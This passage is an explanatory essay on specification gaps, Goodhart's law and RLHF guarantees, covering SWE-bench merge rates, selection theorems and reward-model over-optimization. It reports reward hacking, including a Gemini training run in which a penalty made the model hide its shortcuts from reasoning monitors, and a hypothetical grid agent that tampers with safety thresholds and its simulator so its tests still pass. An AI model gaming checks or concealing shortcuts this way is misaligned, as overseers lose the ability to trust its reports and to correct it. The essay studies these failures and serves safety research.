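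Four of those 15 patches had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not correctly implement the requested function. The reviewers estimated that patches like these would take 26 minutes to fix on average, about a third of the time people had needed to do the whole tasks, so the patches were useful but unfinished. The sample was tiny, and the reviewers were not maintainers of the projects.

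METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a larger comparison with actual maintainers. (A PR, or pull request, is a request to merge a patch.) Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of those human patches.

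Let the measured loss be 1 when a patch fails the tests, and the property loss be 1 when a maintainer would not merge it. The specification gap is the share of patches that pass but a maintainer would reject, minus the share that fail but a maintainer would merge. METR found an average gap of 34.9 percentage points. Some of this gap reflects strict or inconsistent reviewing, since the reviewers also rejected nearly a third of the human patches. To adjust for this, METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, the share of human patches the reviewers accepted, which reduced the gap to 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed.

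The adjustment assumes that reviewers would wrongly reject good patches from models as often as good patches from people. METR also gave each model only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, so METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models could do. But it told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in the 2025 patches.

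Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not solve the problem or because they broke other code. More thorough tests could catch those faults. Other rejections concerned style or structure, which tests of a program's behaviour cannot detect. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a new function to print every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The result on screen was the same as if every line had gone through the function, so no test of the output could detect the difference. But if a maintainer later redirected the function to a file, only the first line of the warning would go there.

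Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that developers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. These rejections narrow the gap, but they were rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid solution for only one.

### Newer models and stricter measures

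The newest model in METR's data dates from September 2025, and the data are weak evidence on whether the gap between test scores and merge rates was widening. Merge rates appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were state of the art at release. Entropic Thoughts, a personal blog, concluded from METR's data that language models had not become better programmers for over a year, but conceded that nobody had measured merge rates for later models as carefully.

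Later results on FrontierCode make that conclusion hard to extend to 2026. The benchmark comes from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks and set the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. Grading combines tests, limits on the size of a change, and code quality reviews by a language model. A patch that breaks any essential condition scores zero.

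In June 2026, Lu and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the 50 hardest tasks, at 13.4%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the same figure for Opus 4.8 and 29.3% for Claude Fable 5. On the 100 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 had scored 34.3%, and LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in October. These two scores are not strictly comparable because Opus 5.5 took a revised version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version scores a run as zero if the model unfairly looked up a solution.

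Newer models therefore meet maintainers' conditions much more often. It is less clear how far this has narrowed the gap, because measuring the gap also requires a score on the same tasks based only on tests. If that score rose equally fast, the gap would be unchanged.

FrontierCode and maintainers' decisions are also proxies for good software. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined patches meant to make programs faster. Of 30 merged patches that the researchers timed, 18 met their criterion for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the patch's own tests also passed on the old code, so they could not show that the patch had changed anything. To avoid this problem, FrontierCode requires a model's new tests to fail on the original code.

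AI-written code can look better than human code after it is merged. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents with human ones. Maintainers reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and code from the agents as a group was less likely to contain warning signs of security problems. The results differed between agents, and maintainers may reverse a change for reasons other than its quality. Still, an AI-written patch that passes its tests is not necessarily worse than a human one.

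### What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification replaces a finite set of tests with a proof about every input. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and proves that the program satisfies it. For a program that sorts numbers, the specification might require only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies this requirement. To exclude that program, the specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input.

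With that addition, the specification covers everything people mean by sorting, so a program proved to meet it sorts every list correctly. In general, a proof shows that the program P meets the specification S on every input. To conclude that P has the intended property I, the designer also needs to know that anything that meets S has I. For sorting, a mathematician can write down I and prove this second step. For the digit classifier, I refers to what people see, and for a patch, it refers partly to how easily someone can change the code years later. In these two cases, evidence for the second step has to come from outside the proof, such as from labelling experiments or maintainers' reviews.

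Verification is still valuable without a proof that the specification captures what people want, because a specification is often much shorter than the program. People can judge a page of requirements without also having to check that thousands of lines of code meet them.

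## How optimization changes the gap between measure and property

METR found a gap of 24 percentage points between passing tests and satisfying maintainers in patches from five models. A new model trained to pass the same tests could have a very different gap, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including ways of passing that no maintainer would accept.

### Why the bound survives selection and the gap may not

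The finite bound holds for every candidate at once, but only for the measured loss. If someone measures the specification gap of a few candidates, no theorem extends the result to the rest.

Suppose a judge marks the replies of 1,000 candidate chatbots as safe or harmful. For 999 of them, 10% of replies are harmful and the judge is always right. The last one writes only harmful replies, in a style that the judge always marks as safe, so its measured risk is zero and its property risk is 100%. The specification gap averages 0.1 percentage points across the candidates, and an audit of 50 chosen at random would miss the last one 95% of the time. But a developer who picks the candidate with the lowest measured loss will pick it. With 10,000 sample replies, the finite bound correctly certifies that its measured risk is at most 2.2%.

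The inequality for wrong labels allows this because it limits the gap only to ρ, the share of wrong labels, and ρ depends on the model when a judge marks the model's own replies. Here ρ is zero for 999 candidates and 100% for the one that wins. When models instead predict labels on a fixed collection of replies, they cannot change ρ, so the limit is the same for all of them.

### Overfitting and exploitation

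The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. Goodhart's law is better known in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the law with a simple model. Each candidate has a true value G and a measured score M = G + ξ, where ξ is the error. Higher is better for both G and M.

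If each score is 1 minus a risk, and the developer computes M on the sample, then ξ is the sum of the generalization gap and the specification gap. Choosing a candidate for its high M tends to select one with a high ξ, which can come from either gap.

Overfitting is selection that inflates the generalization gap, such as picking the coin-flipper who got ten answers right. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law. Exploitation is selection that inflates the specification gap. A generalization bound limits overfitting but not exploitation, no matter how much data comes from the same judge. A fresh sample from the same source distinguishes the two effects, because the coin-flipper will get about five of the next ten questions right, while the dangerous chatbot will score perfectly again.

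### The best of 1,000 candidates

Selecting on a flawed measure can still work well. Suppose G and ξ are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. M then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 standard normal values averages 3.24, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates has an expected score of about 4.6.

True value and error contribute equally to the variation in M, so on average half of any score is true value. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.3, which is higher than the true value of 99% of candidates. Its expected error is also about 2.3, even though the error averages zero across all candidates. An error estimate that is correct for ordinary candidates would therefore be far too low for the winner.

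Choosing from a million candidates raises the expected score to 6.9 and the expected true value to 3.4. Stricter selection widens the gap between score and true value, but it also raises the true value, so a widening gap alone does not show that optimization has become harmful.

The winner's error of 2.3 is overfitting if it came from a small sample, in which case the winner would score about 2.3 on a retest. If the judge consistently overrates the winner's style, the error is exploitation and the winner would score 4.6 again.

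### Heavy-tailed errors

Normally distributed errors are almost never extreme. If extreme errors are much more common, the distribution has a heavy tail, and selecting only the highest scorers can stop favoring candidates with high true values. Suppose half the candidates have a true value of 1 and half have 0, so the average is 0.5. The table gives the average true value of the candidates that score above a threshold, for three kinds of independent error. The probability that the error exceeds x is e^(−x) for the exponential error and 1/x³ for the power-law error, which is always at least 1.

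| Score must exceed | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A good candidate needs an error above 9 to score above 10, and a worthless one needs an error above 10. Under the power law, these errors have probabilities of 1/729 and 1/1,000, so the good candidate is only 1.37 times as likely to succeed. At a threshold of 100, it is 1.03 times as likely. Raising the threshold from 2 to 100 reduces the share of candidates kept from 56%, most of them good, to about one in a million, chosen almost without regard to true value.

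El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this kind for several pairs of distributions, assuming the error is independent of the true value. They model optimization as keeping a smaller and smaller share of top scorers.

| True value | Error | What happens as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Expected true value stops rising and stays level |
| Normal | Normal | Expected true value keeps rising, while the correlation between score and value among those selected slowly approaches zero |
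| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | Expected true value rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation among those selected approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | The correlation among those selected becomes negative |

The effect is called weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it does harm. In the strong cases, the correlation between score and true value turns negative among the selected candidates, so the highest scores tend to belong to the worse ones. A candidate with a low true value needs a bigger error to pass the threshold, and when errors follow a power law, candidates that need bigger errors tend to overshoot the threshold by more.

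A high correlation between score and true value across all candidates gives little protection when only the top scorers are selected. When the true value is bounded and the error follows a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting a share no smaller than about √(1/r² − 1), where r is the correlation before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping about half the candidates. By the same rule, selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

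These results are for particular distributions, and others can behave differently. When the error followed a log-normal distribution, which is also skewed, numerical calculations suggested that the expected true value rises, falls and then rises again. El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not prove this and warn that the calculations may be unreliable.

### When the error depends on the true value

Assuming that the error is independent of true value is a strong assumption, because bad candidates may have more ways to earn a misleading score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's last theorem drops this assumption and constructs a case where the expected true value of the top scorers falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. The error in this case has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, so checking its mean and variance would not reveal the problem. But the error has a heavier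 tail for worse candidates, so strict selection picks the worst ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation system that learns a user's taste by asking whether the next item should be higher or lower on some scale. The user's answers drift towards whatever the system has already shown, and the measure underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The highest true satisfaction was 56,539 points, but the version with the highest measured score reached only 986. They say such a simple simulation is not compelling evidence about real systems.

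Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, examine dependence more systematically. They start with a true value and an error that are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the expected true value of those selected is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the factor of one half from the best-of-1,000 example. Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for a greater than b, which guarantees a positive factor. But a + c is the covariance between the score and the true value, so the factor is positive whenever the two are positively correlated across all candidates. Under joint normality, a measure that is useful on ordinary candidates therefore stays useful under any amount of selection. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this effect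 benign, even though the correlation among the selected candidates goes to zero.

In their other example, the true value is exponentially distributed, and the error follows a power law and tends to be large when the true value is small. The expected true value of the top scorers falls to zero, the lowest possible value. They call a fall "strong" only if it reaches the minimum, so they would class the earlier case, in which the expected value returns to the average, as weak, although the 2024 paper calls it strong.

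In this example, the true value falls because large errors are linked to low value. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that, for a given threshold, it falls faster with a lighter tail, which seems to contradict the lesson that heavy tails are the danger. But a lighter tail also means that fewer candidates reach the threshold. Their formulas imply that, once selection is strict enough, the average true value of those selected roughly equals the share selected, whatever the weight of the tail.

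### How training can turn away from the goal

Training usually changes a single model step by step, rather than drawing a thousand finished models and keeping the best one. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how that path can turn away from the goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and training changes its behaviour to earn more reward. The paper describes each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. In a finite environment, the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and the total expected reward is a weighted sum of the frequencies. The true reward and the proxy reward are therefore two directions with an angle between them.

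In a simplified two-dimensional example, an agent has three hours to divide between solving problems, which take two hours each, and writing polished summaries, which take one hour each. The designers care only about solved problems, but the proxy counts problems and summaries equally, which puts it at 45° to the true reward. The steepest path increases both counts equally until the agent solves one problem and writes one summary, which uses all three hours. The proxy reward is then 2. Training can still raise it by replacing the problem with two more summaries, so the agent ends with three summaries and no solved problems.

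The first stretch of the path goes straight towards the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two is below 90°. The true reward can start to fall at the boundary, where the agent has to give something up to raise the proxy further. Karwowski and colleagues show that each new stretch of the path raises the proxy more slowly than the last, and that the true reward becomes more likely to fall as this happens.

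Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with proxies that ranged from nearly perfect to almost unrelated to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This percentage depends on how they sampled environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate of how often real training goes wrong. But the experiments show that a turning point can appear without any unusual distribution of errors. The paper also cites evidence of the same rise and fall when language models train against reward models.

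If designers know that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most some θ, they can avoid a fall in true reward by stopping training when the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its highest possible rate. In the example, θ is 45°, so the cut-off is 0.71 times the highest rate. Trading the problem for summaries raises the proxy at only 0.32 times that rate, so training stops at one problem and one summary. If the designers had wrongly assumed an angle of at most 15°, the cut-off would have been 0.26, and training would have gone on to trade the problem for summaries, lowering the true reward.

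Early stopping prevented every fall in the true reward in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It has to be safe for every possible true reward within the assumed angle, so it often stops while the actual true reward is still rising. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expensive evaluations of the true reward, such as expert judgement. The guarantee depends on outside information that links the measure to the property, as in the example of two worlds with identical data.

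### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers who want to optimize without limit need a proxy whose best outcome is also acceptable under the true reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about the true reward such a proxy must contain. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and fully maximizes the proxy. They compare the agent's results with those of behaviour chosen without knowledge of the environment or the reward. An untrained robot, for example, will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two cases.

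Their simplest case shows where the information requirement comes from. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being safe, independently of the others, and a one-in-a-million chance of being within the agent's reach. The designers don't know which outcomes will be reachable, but they can imagine dividing the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will be available. The agent will take the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group, so the proxy has to give a safe outcome the highest reward in most groups.

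For that outcome to be safe 90% of the time, the proxy needs at least

0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

per group on average, or 8.5 million bits in all. A person's choice between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 8.5 million choices, about 25 times the number of annotations in BeaverTails. A reward model built on a pretrained language model might get some of the information from ordinary text instead.

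Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far higher. They imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages rare and passing simulation tests. The agent might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. They suggest that a full record of one possible future could take terabytes, and that the designers might have to specify millions or billions of acceptable futures. These figures are guesses, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

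The requirement also depends on how much learning about one outcome reveals about others. The main theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about the next. A second theorem assumes that all outcomes of the same kind have the same reward, but that rewards are still independent across kinds. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement can remain just as large, but they assume that an agent can reach either every outcome of a kind or none. In practice, an agent may be able to reach only some of them. If it could almost always find some future in which the grid works and nobody has tampered with the sensors, the factor of a million would nearly disappear and the lower limit would fall to about 8.5 bits.

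A theorem on limited optimization shows that, under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information, however small, there is some proxy and some level of optimization that let the agent do better than uninformed behaviour. A poor proxy can therefore be useful if the agent does not optimize it too strongly, though the theorem does not identify the right level.

### A penalty that made shortcuts harder to see

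A training run at Google shows how the gap can change in a real language model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well during this run.

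During training, words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

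If those features track the number of shortcuts, silent shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while those the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. A developer who counted words would have seen a large improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut but no silent ones would have missed 11.2% of all shortcuts at the start and 36.4% at the end, so a miss rate measured accurately on the early model would have been far too low for the later one. A generalization bound on the frequency of those words could have been valid throughout.

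In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking in the reasoning stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since models may learn more of them during training anyway. This was also a single small run that did not contribute to any production model. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

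### The case for a limit on optimization

Maier and colleagues use the Goodhart theorems to argue that developers should limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI. No formula fully captures what people want from such systems, so the measure will always differ from the goal. Whether that difference becomes harmful depends on its tail, which nobody can calculate without a formula for the goal. They consider the strong effect a "plausible default" because errors can grow in the many directions that the measure leaves unconstrained. They add that capable agents tend to seek resources and resist correction whatever their final aims (instrumental convergence). They conclude that unlimited optimization is liable to end in an irreversible loss of control, since nobody can locate the turning point in advance.

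The first step is convincing for broad aims such as honesty, but not for every task, since people can specify some tasks, such as sorting, exactly. The theorems are proved, but only for the distributions they specify. Maier and colleagues assume that large AI systems resemble the harmful cases, which they partly acknowledge by calling that regime plausible. They also assume instrumental convergence, and cite philosophers who dispute it.

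If the error is a sum of many small, independent, bounded errors, its tail is thin by Hoeffding's inequality, so having many unconstrained directions is not enough to produce a heavy tail. Heavy tails are more likely when errors reinforce each other, as in feedback between a recommendation system and its users. A single loophole can also produce a heavy tail, as with the judge who always approves one chatbot's style.

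Measured risks lie between 0 and 1, so the theorems about ever-higher scores do not literally apply to them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that the true value may still have a long tail on the harmful side, for instance if rare failures are catastrophic. The error then has a long tail too, since it is the difference between a bounded score and a very low true value. They call this discussion speculative because the error would probably not be independent of the goal.

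Optimization can also strengthen the link between a measure and a goal, as it does for hinge loss and the error rate when training can reach every function. In the single-weight example, training could not reach every function, and the model that minimized hinge loss was nearly always wrong. Whether optimization strengthens the link therefore depends on which functions training can reach as well as on the measure.

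Without a formula, developers can still ask trusted experts to check a sample of outputs at several stages of training, and stop training if the true results get worse. These checks would detect many turning points as they happen, even if nobody could predict them. They fail when the experts cannot recognize the problem, as with subtle tampering in the SmartVault, or when the first serious failure is irreversible. The argument for setting a limit in advance is much stronger in those cases.

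Even there, the argument does not determine where the limit should be. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early or restricting the size of the model, but nobody can tell whether a given limit is low enough without locating the turning point. Developers would also need a measure of how much optimization has taken place, and that measure can become a target too, as in Kaplan's objection to a cap on pretraining loss.

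## Guarantees for models trained on human preferences

Trusted experts can check a sample of outputs, but they cannot score every reply a language model writes during training. Developers therefore train a second model to predict people's judgements, then optimize the language model against those predictions. Researchers have recently proved several bounds for this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each theorem refers to a true reward, and how useful the theorem is depends on whether that reward is what people want or only what their choices reveal.

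### From choices to a trained model

Developers start with a reference model, a language model that already gives reasonable answers. It writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. To turn many such choices into a score, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which every answer has a reward r and a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b))))

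Answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88% of the time.

A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number, its estimate of r. Training maximizes the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choices, which is equivalent to minimizing the logistic loss, where the margin is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The theorems on surrogate losses therefore connect a low loss to few wrongly predicted choices.

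Developers then train the language model π to maximize

(average score from the reward model) − λ · KL(π‖π_ref)

The KL penalty penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model π_ref. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this helps preserve abilities from earlier training. If training finds the best possible π, each answer's probability is proportional to its probability under π_ref times e^(r/λ). With λ = 0.5, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies the odds of the first over the second by about 7.4. A smaller λ means stronger optimization of the reward.

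A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the reference model unchanged. It generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score.

### Three places where a proxy enters

- People's choices stand in for what they want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball.
- The reward model stands in for people's choices. It learns from a limited number of comparisons and may misjudge unfamiliar answers.
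- A finite training run stands in for maximizing the reward model's score on all prompts. The trained language model may score well on its training prompts and worse on new ones.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the loss is 1 minus the reward model's score. The generalization gap is then the drop in average score from training prompts to new prompts. The specification gap is the sum of the reward model's error in predicting people's choices and the difference between those choices and what the designers want. Collecting more comparisons can reduce the reward model's error, but not the difference between people's choices and what the designers want.

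### A bound for a reward that is already known

A training algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the trained model's result on any prompt. Because no single example matters much, the model's average result on the sample must be close to its expected result. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to show that the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most order 1/√n for n prompts, apart from logarithmic factors, so four times as many prompts roughly halve the bound.

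The theorem requires two strong assumptions. The first is that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and answer. The second, which Li and colleagues call feature coverage, is that the training prompts cover nearly all the combinations of features that can arise with new prompts, and that the uncovered remainder shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

Training also uses the true reward directly, so the theorem involves no human choices and no reward model, which makes learning much easier. If the prompts cover every direction in the space of features, the gradient is zero only at the true weights, and a finite sample recovers the reward exactly. But to reach the 1/√n rate, the proof uses n² steps of gradient ascent, or n⁴ if each step uses a single prompt. For 1,000 prompts, that is a million or a trillion steps. Li and colleagues tested the predictions in simulations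 with 24 and 32 features.

The "true reward" is therefore whatever function the developer supplies. A function that rewards an even number of letters would qualify if one feature recorded whether the count was even. Li and colleagues warn that anyone who applies their guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification could underestimate alignment errors. They add that a stable algorithm will carry biases from the training data into the deployed model.

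### How training magnifies a reward model's errors

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, allow for a reward model that makes mistakes. They bound the difference between the objective that developers measure and the one they would measure with the true reward. For a fixed language model, n prompts and k answers per prompt, the limit has three terms:

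- The sampling term is (1 + 2λτ) · (√(ln(4/δ)/2n) + √(ln(4/δ)/2nk)).
- The reward-shift term is C · √L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data that trained it, and C is the coverage coefficient.
- The clipping term is λ times the average amount that clipping removes from the KL penalty.

Developers estimate the KL penalty from sampled answers. For each answer, they take the difference between its log probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. This difference can be extreme for a few answers, so developers clip it at ±τ. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but changes the objective, and more data does not undo the change.

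With λ = 0.1, τ = 5, 10,000 prompts and four answers to each, the sampling term is 0.044 at 95% confidence. A million prompts reduce it to 0.0044, but the other two terms stay the same.

The coverage coefficient measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the answers used to train the reward model. Its square is the sum, over all prompt-answer pairs, of the square of the pair's probability after training, divided by the pair's probability in the reward model's training data.

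Suppose 99% of the answers in that data are plain and 1% are flattering, and the reward model scores plain answers correctly but overrates flattering ones by 0.5. Then L is 0.01 × 0.5², or 0.0025, and √L is 0.05. If training raises the share of flattering answers to 50%, C is √(0.5²/0.99 + 0.5²/0.01), or about 5.

| Flattering answers after training | Coverage coefficient | Limit on average reward error | Actual average error |
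|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The reward model's average error grows a hundredfold by the last row, even though the model does not change. If the data contained no flattering answers, C would be infinite and the theorem would not apply.

For best-of-n selection from the same kind of answers, C is n/√(2n − 1) if no two answers have the same score. This is about 7 for n = 100 and 22 for n = 1,000. If √L is 0.05, the bound on the reward error exceeds 1 for n = 1,000, so it is vacuous for rewards between 0 and 1.

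Tang and colleagues define L by comparison with a target reward and note that preference labels typically do not reveal that target. The value of L depends on which target is chosen. Suppose the reward model overrates flattering answers because people do. If the target is the reward behind people's choices, L and the reward-shift term are both zero, however far training goes. If the target is what people want on reflection, L is still 0.0025, but no number of ordinary comparisons would reveal this.

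### Guarantees without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains π without a separate reward model. The formula for the best π can be rearranged to give the reward, which equals λ · ln(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. This constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can fit π directly to the choices.

The method can still over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality, as judged by GPT-4, depends on distance from the reference model in much the same way as it does with a separate reward model. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that DPO's win rate against the initial model rose during the first few passes through the data and then fell.

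Their remedy, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate parts and fits a model to each. When generating an answer, it adjusts the models' ratings to make them comparable, then uses the lowest rating for each possible answer. PEPO is therefore unlikely to produce an answer that one model overrates by chance.

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO performs nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. Their bound on the performance gap shrinks like 1/√N for N comparisons and grows with the coverage coefficient of the policy PEPO is compared to. The corresponding guarantee for DPO requires data that cover every possible policy, including bad ones.

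The proof treats prompts and answers as entries in a finite table. The limit includes, inside the square root, the number of prompts times the square of the number of answers. With 1,000 prompts and 1,000 possible answers, that factor is a billion, and N would have to exceed it before the limit became informative. The experiments are better evidence for real language models. On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, PEPO's version of an 8-billion-weight Llama model beat the initial model 76.1% of the time, compared with 70.7% and 69.7% for two earlier remedies.

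The theorem defines the ground truth as the Bradley–Terry reward that generated the choices. PEPO protects against errors that differ between parts of the data. If most annotators like flattery, every part contains that preference, and all the models learn it.

### A floor that more labels cannot lower

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) explicitly models what people want. A person's values lead to an internal judgement, which leads to the feedback a learner sees, and each step can lose information. The capacity of this channel limits how many bits one piece of feedback can carry about the person's values.

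Suppose a case has M equally likely correct answers, and the learner's answer is either right or wrong. Cao uses Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information, to show that

true risk ≥ 1 − (capacity + 1) / log₂ M

with capacity in bits. If M is 1,024 and the feedback carries 3 bits, the learner must be wrong at least 60% of the time. With 6 bits, the floor is 30%. The number of training examples does not appear.

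This result assumes that each new case has its own target, which the context does not reveal, and that the learner receives one piece of feedback about it, so labels from other cases cannot help. Preference training is often different, because thousands of comparisons may reflect the same lasting values. If people make independent random mistakes, those comparisons can together carry far more than 3 bits, which lowers the floor. More comparisons still add nothing about a subtle harm that everyone misses. I think the theorem is best read as a limit on each judgement, not as proof that larger preference datasets are useless.

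Cao pairs the floor with a PAC-Bayes upper bound, which normally covers only the loss computed from feedback. The bound also covers the true risk if the training data come from the same mixture of cases as the floor and the measured loss is the expected true loss given the feedback and context. Computing that loss requires the missing information about how feedback relates to values. Cao also offers a weaker assumption, that the true loss is at most α times the measured loss, plus β. The earlier limit of R_meas + ρ has this form, with α = 1 and β = ρ.

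Cao shows that capacity also limits the expected complexity term, but this limit is loose. It allows the KL divergence to grow in proportion to the number of examples, so even after dividing by that number, the limit is at least √(capacity/2), with capacity in natural units. It reaches 100% when capacity is about 2.9 bits. A particular model's divergence may be much smaller, but capacity alone cannot give a useful limit for richer feedback.

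### Experiments with an artificial "gold" reward

Measuring over-optimization with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion weights and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized language models against these smaller models and recorded the gold score throughout.

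Gold scores first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward models' own scores kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold scores:

- For best-of-n, the gain was d · (α − β·d).
- For reinforcement learning, it was d · (α − β·ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

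Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimize noticeably more. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

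A recent study measures the effect of data more precisely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat the rewards of different answers as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. If the trained model stays within a KL divergence of K and learns from M comparisons, its average true reward can rise by at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2M)))

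M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the largest of 2M normal values grows only as the square root of the logarithm of M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 therefore raises the data limit only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, and doubling the original limit would take about a trillion comparisons. The full theorem replaces M with a smaller number when only some answers suit a given prompt.

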